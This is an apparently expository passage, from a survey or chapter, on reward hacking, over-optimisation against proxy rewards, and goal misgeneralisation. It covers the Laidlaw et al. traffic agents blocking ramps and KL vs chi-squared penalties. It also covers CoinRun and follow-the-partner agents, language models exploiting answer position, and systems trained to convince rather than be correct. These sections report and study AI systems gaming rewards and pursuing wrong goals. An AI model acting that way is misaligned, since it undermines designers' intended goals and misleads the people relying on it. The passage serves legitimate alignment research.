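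Ranking by margin does not require knowing the spurious features, but the researchers had to know them to make the ties. In both language tasks, they changed attributes they had planted themselves. Neither this work nor the original paper on tie training tests whether the method reduces length bias or sycophancy in ordinary preference data.

### Other ways to reduce reliance on shortcuts

RRM (Liu and colleagues, 2025) also adds neutral pairs, but it labels them as ties instead of picking a winner at random, and it applies only to reward models. Kim and colleagues (2025) create altered versions of responses specifically to counter length bias. According to *Selective Tie Learning*, both methods keep many of the added pairs even after filtering, which increases the compute needed for training.

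Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, change the training objective instead of the data. Their method, PRISM, trains the reward model to keep its scores the same when features such as verbosity, tone or sycophancy vary. It targets several shortcuts together, unlike a length penalty, which addresses only one. They report that the reward models were more accurate on several kinds of unfamiliar data, and that policies trained with these models relied less on shortcuts.

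Methods that change the objective could be combined with methods that change the data. Moya and colleagues leave a direct comparison between tie training and other remedies to future work, so it is unclear which would work best for a large model trained on real preferences.

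## Optimising a policy against a correlated reward

Training a policy to raise a reward changes which situations occur. If a rare situation earns a high reward, the policy learns to bring it about more often. Optimisation therefore causes a distribution shift towards situations that had little influence on the original correlation between the proxy and the target.

### Faster traffic and blocked ramps

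*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers. The designer wants to reduce total commuting time and uses average speed as the proxy. While the self-driving cars behave like ordinary drivers, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But when reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, optimises average speed, the self-driving cars stop on the on-ramps, blocking them. Traffic already on the highway then moves freely, which raises the average speed, while everyone behind the ramps waits indefinitely.

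Human drivers almost never block ramps, so blocked ramps barely affect the correlation under ordinary driving. Suppose that at 9,999 moments out of 10,000 the two rewards are equal, at +1 half the time and −1 the other half. At the remaining moment, a ramp is blocked, and the proxy reward is 5 while the true reward is −50. The correlation is still 0.87. A policy that keeps the ramp blocked all the time averages a proxy reward of 5 and a true reward of −50.

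### Two definitions of reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy reward while doing worse on the true one, but researchers disagree about the baseline for "worse". In 2022, Skalse and colleagues called a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Hardly any proxy meets this strict standard because, according to Laidlaw and colleagues, it must equal the true reward up to scaling.

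Laidlaw and colleagues compare everything with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Their definition has two parts:

- A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward, over the states and actions that the base policy visits, is r, and r is above zero.
- Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

The first part excludes rewards that were never sensible proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The second sets a threshold, so a mediocre policy that still beats the base policy does not count.

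Suppose the base policy has a true reward of 5. Training raises this to 9, and further training lowers it to 6, while the proxy reward rises throughout. The proxy is hackable by the strict standard because the true reward fell from 9 to 6. This isn't reward hacking by the newer definition, since 6 is better than the original 5. If the base policy had scored 7, the same final policy would count as reward hacking. The newer definition is much more useful for telling good proxies from bad ones, but whether a policy counts as reward hacking under it depends on the base policy.

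### A lower bound on the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

Each gain is the improvement over the base policy, in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The last symbol, χ², is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's. It is the average of

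(frequency under the new policy / frequency under the base policy) − 1

over the new policy's visits. It is zero if the two policies visit everything equally often, and very large if the new policy spends much of its time where the base policy almost never went.

The formula comes from splitting the proxy, in standardised units, into r times the true reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward under the base policy. The remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), so for a given χ² it can add at most √((1 − r²) × χ²) to the average proxy reward. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward, and dividing that gain by r converts it into units of true reward.

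Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy gain is one standard deviation. The remainder then has a standard deviation of 0.6. If χ² is 1, the bound is (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5, so the true reward must have improved by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4, the bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so an improvement is possible but not guaranteed. The guarantee disappears once χ² exceeds about 2.8.

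In the invented traffic example, the policy that always blocks the ramp has a χ² of 9,999. The upper bound on the loss is 51 standard deviations, and the actual loss is 45.

A developer can use the bound by maximising the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ². The penalty has to be heavier when the correlation is weaker. This can prevent reward hacking, but it may not produce any improvement. For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy improves both rewards, yet no policy raises the bound above zero. The bound also requires the new policy to avoid any state or action that the base policy never visits.

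### Why the penalty must cover states

Developers of language models usually penalise changes in action probabilities instead, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new policy's choices, of

log(probability under the new policy / probability under the base policy).

When an agent acts over many steps, small changes in its choices can add up to a large change in the states it reaches. One of Laidlaw and colleagues' environments simulates patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures the patient's health, while the proxy prioritises reducing the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step has similar action probabilities, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

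In a simplified version, the base policy chooses a low or a high dose with equal probability. A low dose raises glucose by one unit and a high dose lowers it by one. After 1,000 doses, glucose has a standard deviation of about 32 units around its starting level. A policy that chooses the low dose 55% of the time differs very little from the base policy at any single dose, with a χ² of 0.01 between their action probabilities. But over 1,000 doses it raises glucose by 100 units on average.

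Laidlaw and colleagues study a broad family of penalties on action probabilities, which includes KL and chi-squared. They prove that for any penalty in this family, at any scale, there is an environment where some policy beats the base policy on the penalised proxy but earns less true reward. In the environment they construct, this policy is slightly more likely than the base policy to leave a good state for a bad one from which it cannot return.

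The problem does not arise for a chatbot that gives one response to each prompt. The whole response is a single action and no later state depends on it, so penalising actions is the same as penalising states and actions together. The two penalties can differ when a model holds a long conversation or uses tools.

### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in the traffic and glucose simulators and in three other environments. In a pandemic simulator, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy omits negative political consequences. In a simple game, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. In the language-model test, a large reward model supplies the "true" reward and a smaller one supplies the proxy.

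The penalty on states used another network, trained to distinguish states visited by the new policy from those visited by the base policy. Its output was used to estimate the ratio of how often the two policies visit a given state. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | KL on states and actions | Chi-squared on states and actions |
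|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Same as actions | Same as actions |

Optimising without a penalty led to reward hacking in every environment. In glucose control, neither the KL nor the chi-squared penalty improved on the base policy when applied only to actions. When applied to both states and actions, the chi-squared penalty came close to the −43.4 that training on the true reward achieved. The KL penalty did almost as well, so most of the improvement came from including states.

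The two penalties differed much less in the language-model results. The chi-squared penalty beat the KL penalty by 0.13, which is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 among the KL runs, although the chi-squared runs varied less. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a language model directly on the larger reward model because they had found that a policy could hack that one too with enough optimisation.

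### How a KL penalty can fail

The chi-squared penalty increases much more than the KL penalty when a new policy favours responses that were very rare under the base policy. Suppose a kind of response makes up 1% of the base policy's output and 10% of the new policy's. The KL divergence is 0.14 and χ² is 0.82. If the base policy had produced it only 0.01% of the time, KL would rise to 0.60 and χ² to almost 100.

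This difference matters when errors in the proxy are heavy-tailed. Such errors can make strict selection useless, and Kwa and colleagues prove that they can also make a KL penalty ineffective. If rewards under the base policy are heavy-tailed, policies can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x of at least 1, and is independent of quality. Under the base policy, one response in a billion has an error above 1,000. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time raises the average proxy reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15. A policy that produces errors above a million, but only 0.001% of the time, raises it by the same amount with a KL divergence of just 0.0003. Neither policy improves the true reward, because responses with large errors are no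 better than the rest, which makes this the policy-training version of catastrophic Goodhart.

A chi-squared penalty would be large for both policies, since χ² is about 100,000 for the first and 100 million for the second. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves a related result for Rényi divergences, a family that includes log(1 + χ²). With a fixed limit on such a divergence, the proxy reward stays bounded, provided its tail is no heavier than those of a broad class of distributions, some of which are heavy-tailed.

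The KL penalty works much better if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that when quality is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, gradually relaxing the penalty raises the true reward without limit.

The evidence that two open reward models have light-tailed scores came from two tests. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, also scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. Starling's results on the random tokens were ambiguous.

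A search for token sequences that the Starling reward model would score unusually highly found one that scored about 1.9 points above an average response, but the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to generate it. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chat model and gain only about 0.02 points on average. Selecting the best of many ordinary responses would gain far more for the same divergence.

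These measurements make catastrophic Goodhart look unlikely for the two models tested. Even with heavy tails, the theorem shows only that the bad policies exist, and training may not find them. A developer can rule them out by capping the reward. For capped rewards, *Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses "heavy tail" differently, to mean that many responses score close to the maximum.

### Over-optimisation curves

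Even without catastrophic Goodhart, the true reward can rise during training and then fall. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues measured it in 2022 using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. As the policy's KL divergence K from the base policy increased, the gold reward at first rose roughly in proportion to √K, then declined. The curve √K − 0.1K has this shape, peaking at K = 25 and returning to zero at K = 100.

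Selection among normally distributed rewards should produce the square root. The best of n responses is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above average when n is large, and choosing it produces a KL divergence of roughly log n. Each further unit of divergence therefore adds less reward than the one before, even with a perfect proxy. The later decline comes from errors in the proxy.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same pattern of over-optimisation across training methods and model sizes. Over-optimisation also occurs when a policy is trained directly on preferences, sometimes before it has seen the whole dataset once.

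The same KL divergence can be safer for one model than for another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports tests of a method that does not tie the policy to a base policy. In Pythia models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters, the divergence grew steadily without an immediate collapse, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised severely at similar divergences. Training with a KL penalty remained stable.

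The safe amount of optimisation should also depend on how much data trained the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive an upper limit on the improvement in true reward:

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward among responses, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the base policy cannot raise this limit and may lead the policy to exploit errors in the proxy.

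With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the logarithm is 6.4 and the limit is 3.6 standard deviations. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the limit by only 5%, to about 3.8.

Aouad and colleagues tested this relation with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula's shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. The theory treats the quality of each response as independent, so a comparison gives information only about the responses compared. But real reward models learn features that many responses share, including spurious ones. The formula also gives an upper limit on how much a policy can gain, but does not predict how far its true reward will fall if optimisation goes too far.

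### Training against every reward that fits

The chi-squared penalty still optimises one particular proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy. For each policy they calculate which of these rewards would give the worst result, then train the policy to do as well as possible on that one. If g is the proxy gain, the worst possible true gain is

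r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

This bound is tighter than the earlier one because raising the proxy uses up part of the divergence, leaving less for exploiting errors. With r = 0.8 and g = 1, the guaranteed gain at χ² = 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.8. At χ² = 4 the bound hardly changes, from −0.25 to −0.24. Both bounds reach zero at the same divergence, so they guarantee improvement over the same range.

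The table compares the true reward from the two methods in Liu and colleagues' own runs. These runs used the same five environments, but their scores are not directly comparable with those in the earlier table.

| Environment | Base policy | Chi-squared penalty | Worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
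| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |

Worst-case training improved on the base policy by about a quarter less than the chi-squared penalty did in traffic and the tomato game, and by about a third less in language-model training. It did no worse than the penalty in the other two environments. In one of these, the pandemic simulator, the chi-squared penalty did slightly worse than the base policy, while worst-case training did better. The comparison favours the chi-squared method because its developers chose the penalty strength using the true reward, which a designer normally cannot observe.

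The policies improved less, but they were much less exposed to bad rewards. Their worst possible result rose from about 19,600 standard deviations below the base policy to 268 below in traffic, and from 1.84 below to 0.10 below in language-model training. Keeping the base policy would score exactly zero on this measure, so the trained policies still had no guarantee of improvement, and training had not found the safest policy available.

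Knowing more about the true reward can reduce the loss in performance. In another version, Liu and colleagues assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. The resulting policy scored −675 in traffic, almost as high as the chi-squared method, and −9.90 in the pandemic simulator, better than either method in the table.

Choosing r is difficult. In glucose control, worst-case training scored −33.3 with r set to 0.8, but −169.3 with r set to 0.1, far below the base policy. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating r from a sample of states and actions whose true reward is known, but a sample can easily miss the cases that matter. In the invented traffic example, a random sample of 1,000 moments has a 90% chance of containing no blocked ramp. The estimated correlation would then be 1, and both methods would impose no penalty.

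### Repairing the reward

Keeping close to a base policy is less attractive when the base policy is poor. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill change the proxy reward instead in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025). They train a policy on the proxy, then ask for comparisons between its behaviour and that of a reference policy, which need not be very good. They use these comparisons to train a network that corrects the proxy, and repeat the process.

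In the traffic example, a judge would prefer ordinary driving to cars blocking a ramp, but the proxy gives blocking the ramp a higher reward. The training procedure favours correcting this by lowering the reward for blocking the ramp rather than raising the reward for ordinary driving. It also discourages corrections where the proxy's ranking already matches the judge's. Both effects weaken over time, in case the proxy is wrong in other ways.

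Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that this method matched or outperformed the alternatives on a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, and needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The comparisons came from a simulated judge with access to the true reward. Human judges would have to recognise for themselves what was wrong with the optimised policy's behaviour.

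## Agents that learn the wrong goal

Correcting the reward function does not always prevent an agent from learning the wrong goal. If some other outcome always accompanies the reward in training, an agent that pursues that outcome receives as much reward as one that pursues what the designer wanted.

### Skill without the intended goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. An agent that has lost its skills does nothing sensible and may get stuck. An agent whose goal has misgeneralised does badly even by its training reward, whereas one that hacks its reward scores well on a faulty reward. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems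 better at convincing people that they were correct, but no better at being correct.

Shah and colleagues, whose apple-gathering agent kept collecting useless shields, add that the model must still be capable of the intended task in the new conditions. They provisionally count a model as capable if a little tuning would make it do the task well. The model must also behave as if it were performing some other task, but it need not represent a goal internally.

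Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for an agent to pursue the wrong goal competently in a new setting. First, training must be varied enough to build robust skills, since otherwise the agent tends to memorise sequences of actions that fail elsewhere. Second, some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but diverge from it in the new setting. Most realistic tasks meet both conditions, so the outcome depends mainly on which goal is easier to learn. A proxy may be easier because it involves simpler features than the intended goal, or because the agent achieves it more often and so gets more frequent feedback.

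### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels with different layouts, but always put the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still got past the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

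The agent did pick up some coins. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with an invisible coin, the agent's average reward hardly changed, which suggests that it had only been running into coins by accident.

The agent might have learned to move right, or to reach the wall where the coin used to be. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, so "move right" is the better description. The training method uses two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was beside the wall, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference. The two networks had therefore learned different proxies for the coin.

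Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more randomisation reduced it further. In Shah and colleagues' version, varying the coin's position within the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

Other tasks needed more varied training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the agent still relied partly on location until the region was quite large.

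### Collecting keys and following a partner

In another of their mazes, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each opening used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. Every key could therefore earn a reward in training, but in a test maze with ten keys and five chests, five of the keys were useless. In the test mazes, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the last chest. It sometimes also tried to reach the on-screen pictures of the keys it was carrying.

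Shah and colleagues found a more harmful case in an existing agent that nobody had designed to fail. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each time, earning a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, it sometimes had an expert partner that visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow this partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent kept following and did far worse than a policy that moved at random.

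The agent's inputs included the rewards it had just received, so it had the information it needed to stop following its partner. No reward had ever depended on following the partner, but the agent had also been trained separately to predict the partner's relative position, which may have made following easier to learn.

When Shah and colleagues instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. It had lost competence, but this turned out much better than skilfully following the wrong partner. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, note that theoretical work often compares an agent's performance with the best possible, which does not distinguish harmful results from disappointing ones. They instead measure harm by comparing the result with what would have happened if nobody had deployed the agent. By that standard, the agent that follows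 a bad partner does harm, while the CoinRun agent that misses the coin is merely useless.

### Preferences left over from earlier training

These experiments show that an agent can learn the wrong goal, but not how to predict which one. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict the goal from an agent's training history. Their agents moved through small random mazes, which they saw as images, towards an object with a particular colour and shape. They earned 1 point for reaching it and lost 0.1 points for every other step.

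Brown and Young trained one agent on each of 12 objects, the 12 combinations of three colours and four shapes. They then made eight copies of each agent and retrained each copy on a different red or black object, which gave 108 agents in all. Another 190 agents trained with distractors, objects that earned nothing. Brown and Young tested all 298 agents 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs from a set of 24 objects, some of which had colours or shapes that had never been goals.

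Nothing in training required the agents to choose consistently between two objects. To see whether they did, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and predicted that the agent would choose A over B with probability

σ(score of A − score of B).

This is the same formula that reward models use for pairs of responses. If an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73%, it should choose A over C 88% of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest. Averaged over all agents, with and without distractors, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of held-out pairs, excluding near-ties.

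Among the 108 agents trained without distractors, shape usually mattered more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, though one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. Of the colours, black, which was also the colour of the walls, mattered least.

Early goals had lasting effects. After training on a blue diamond and then a red cross, an agent still scored blue objects and diamonds much higher than an agent trained only on the red cross did. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened that feature, and the agent learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross scored crosses much lower than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation, in which one feature prevents a network from learning another.

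### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, replaces each network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes. These "latent" numbers determine a value for each feature, and an object's value v is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. The model predicts that an agent alone with one object will reach it with probability p = σ(v). It then simulates each training stage by adjusting the ten numbers to increase

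p + τ × h(p),

where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). The second term is largest when p is one half, so it stops the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. Without a distractor, the sum is highest when v = 1/τ. The fitted value of τ is about 0.70, so training raises the goal's value to about 1.43, which makes p 81%.

The increase spreads to other objects according to their similarity to the goal. If training runs until it settles, a feature's value changes by

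(1/τ − v) × k(feature, goal) / k(goal, goal),

where v is the goal's value before the stage begins and k is a measure of similarity that Brown and Young fitted to the agents' behaviour. A feature's similarity to itself determines how strongly it drives generalisation. This is 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. Red and crosses have a similarity of −0.4 to each other, so k(goal, goal) for a red cross is 8.9 + 4.5 − 0.8 = 12.6. Crosses receive 67% of any increase in the red cross's value, and red receives 33%.

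The table applies the formula to four training histories, using the fitted similarities and assuming that every value starts at zero.

| Training | Value of red | Value of crosses | Value of diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

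After training on the red diamond, the red cross is already worth 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. It needs only another 0.83 to reach 1.43, and crosses get 67% of that increase. Their value ends at 0.36, compared with 0.97 after training on the red cross alone. Diamonds keep nearly all their value because the second stage gives the agent no reason to stop pursuing them. Reversing the two stages makes crosses worth more than diamonds, even though the agent meets the same two goals.

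The full method uses the same 57 fitted numbers for all the agents. The next table compares it with simpler versions. The error is the average KL divergence between the actual and predicted frequencies of reaching one object, the other, or neither.

| Method | Error on held-out agents | Fitted on one training stage, tested on two |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
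| Using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probabilities for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

An agent's earlier training matters, because predictions based only on the last stage are much worse. The order of the stages matters much less on average. Brown and Young found strong order effects only when the two goals shared a feature, and they suggest that the model may not fully capture these effects. The error of 0.153 could also be improved, since scores fitted directly to each agent's behaviour reach 0.092, though those scores cannot be used to predict anything about an untested agent.

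The method needs a list of relevant features and data on how similar agents behaved. It also assumes that the values an agent places on individual features add up, so it could not represent an agent that pursued red crosses and blue diamonds but avoided red diamonds and blue crosses. Brown and Young used one type of network, one training algorithm and one random seed per training history.

The finding about shape may not carry over to other agents. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. The method would need new similarities for a different network or different images.

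### Can behaviour identify a goal?

Saying that an agent learned the wrong goal assumes that it has a goal, and more than one goal can fit the same behaviour. Before the test with the permeable wall, "move right" and "go to the wall" explained the CoinRun agent's behaviour equally well. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other descriptions might fit too.

Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test of whether an agent's path is better explained by the agent pursuing some goal or by it being a "device" that follows a fixed rule involving no goal. In a small grid, they simulated a policy that always went to the place where the goal used to be, and the test gave a probability of over 99.9% that it was pursuing a goal. The probability was 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and otherwise moved at random. But the result depends on which goals the test includes and the prior probability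 given to each. Langosco and colleagues say that choosing these is generally hard, and that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for cases where two goals produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. It proves that training under this ambiguity may lead to goal misgeneralisation. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises the more basic objection that goal-directedness is not an objective, measurable property. On this view, saying that a system pursues a goal describes only how well a formal model fits it.

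The objection hardly weakens Brown and Young's results, because they use scores to predict choices and most of the predictions were right. It matters more for predicting what an agent would do in a very different situation. Scores fitted to pairs of stationary objects in mazes may not predict what the agent would do if the objects moved, or if it could make new ones.

Behaviour can also mislead a tester who knows which goals to look for. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may fail to reach a goal because it lacks the skill, and that a system with a different goal may behave well because doing so is useful to it. The paper therefore combines behavioural tests with probes of the agent's internal representations.

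Examining an agent's network can provide evidence that its behaviour does not. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found eleven channels in a trained network that tracked the location of a goal, and they could partly control where the agent went by changing them. They also concluded that the network pursued several goals depending on the context, which means there may be no single goal to identify in a network like that.

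### Choosing levels by regret

A designer may not need to identify the proxy if training can find the situations where it fails. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why these situations have little effect on ordinary training. Suppose cheese is worth 1 point and is in the corner in 999 of every 1,000 training mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner loses only 0.001 points on average. Training that stops once an agent is within 0.01 points of the best possible average can therefore produce this agent. It may earn nothing after deployment if the cheese is never in the corner.

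Their alternative trains the agent against an adversary that chooses levels with high regret, meaning the agent earns much less than the best possible policy would. For the agent that always goes to the corner, regret is close to zero when the cheese is in the corner and as high as 1 when it is elsewhere. The adversary therefore keeps choosing mazes with the cheese elsewhere until the agent learns to find it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its average reward is within ε of the best possible on any mix of the available levels.

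An adversary that looked only for low rewards could waste training on mazes where the cheese is unreachable. Regret is zero in those mazes because no policy could do better.

They tested two methods of this kind in three environments. One method stores levels with high estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. The other also edits those levels to make similar ones. In the mazes with cheese in the corner and in a version of keys and chests, ordinary training led to the wrong goal until the right and wrong goals required different behaviour in about 10% of levels. In a third environment, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, 1% was enough for ordinary training to succeed. Both regret-based methods succeeded at 1% in the corner mazes. With exact regret values, the editing method remained very robust in all three environments at every nonzero share they tested, even one level in 100,000.

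Calculating exact regret requires a program that can solve each level, which is rarely available outside simple games. A practical estimate subtracts the agent's latest score from its best score on that level. In keys and chests, the editing method did worse than ordinary training when it used this estimate. When chests are scarce, the agent is unlikely to get a high score by luck, so the estimate misses much of the regret.

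The method also needs levels that separate the two goals. If no training level does, replaying levels cannot help, and editing them helps only if the edits can create one that does. The reward must also be correct in these rare levels, but for a robot or a language model, the reward may be least reliable in unusual situations.

### From small agents to language models

Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They showed it ten examples of a computer evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the computer asked for their values before answering. When they then gave Gopher the expression 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?". Its instructions were to answer once it had all the values, but in every example the computer had asked a question first.

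Reinforcement learning can produce a similar effect in a language model. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a model trained on multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always option A. Every reward was correct, but the model learned to choose by position. It could select A even when its reasoning supported a different, correct answer.

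In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) first trained a small model to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. The same questions appeared under both labels. They then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A, without rewarding either name. The model began answering almost always as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labelled B.

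The questions were the same, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them. The result was similar in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and when two different sets of questions replaced the labels. But Barzdukas and colleagues had deliberately trained both characters into the model beforehand, so their experiment shows how reinforcement learning can select between existing patterns of behaviour, but not whether ordinary training creates them.

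Brown and Young hope their work will eventually help explain how training shapes the values of large models, which are also trained in several stages. Their agents, however, started from random parameters and had at most two stages of training. A language model has already learned many concepts before reinforcement learning begins. This may make the intended goal easier to learn, but it also gives the model many more proxies that it could learn instead.

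Nobody yet knows how common goal misgeneralisation is in practice. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce it, so the examples provide little evidence about its frequency. They suggest changing features that never varied in training, such as the coin's position, and measuring how many of these changes cause the failure.

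## Concepts and character traits outside the conditions they were learned in

Anyone watching the maze agents could see that they were supposed to get the cheese. With concepts such as happiness or harm, people may be unsure what counts in circumstances nobody has met before. A system that learned the concept from labelled examples then needs an answer the examples don't contain.

### Happiness learned from smiling faces

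Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) discusses a proposal Bill Hibbard made in 2001. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build this learned recognition into more intelligent machines as their basic motive, so that human happiness rewarded them. Yudkowsky had objected that such a machine would cover the galaxy in tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that it would recognise expressions better than any human and would certainly not be fooled by the smiley faces.

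The essay's answer is that a system can tell two things apart and still put them in the same class. Suppose the training set has three smiles labelled positive and eight other pictures, of frowns, cats, a boat and a car, labelled negative. The system later meets 11 new pictures, including one human smile and two molecular smiley faces. One rule accepts only the human smile, and another also accepts the molecular faces. Both rules fit the training set perfectly, and all 2,048 ways of labelling the new pictures are consistent with it. Which rule the system adopts depends on how it generalises, as with "green" and "grue".

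Yudkowsky adds that the intended boundary depends on what the designer values. Hibbard rejects the molecular faces because he does not want the machine to produce them. Someone sorting paintings, however, would call the Mona Lisa a smile, even though it is only paint. Some new cases also raise questions that nobody considered when labelling the training data. A machine trained on pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not learn whether switching off a patient's life support is murder, because no one was on life support then.

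Training strongly favours some rules over others, so the number of rules that fit is weak evidence about which one it will find. But as with the two clients who supplied identical photographs, the labels alone don't determine the answer in the new cases. The system's tendencies may or may not lead it to the answer the designer would give, and good results on ordinary smiles are little help in predicting which.

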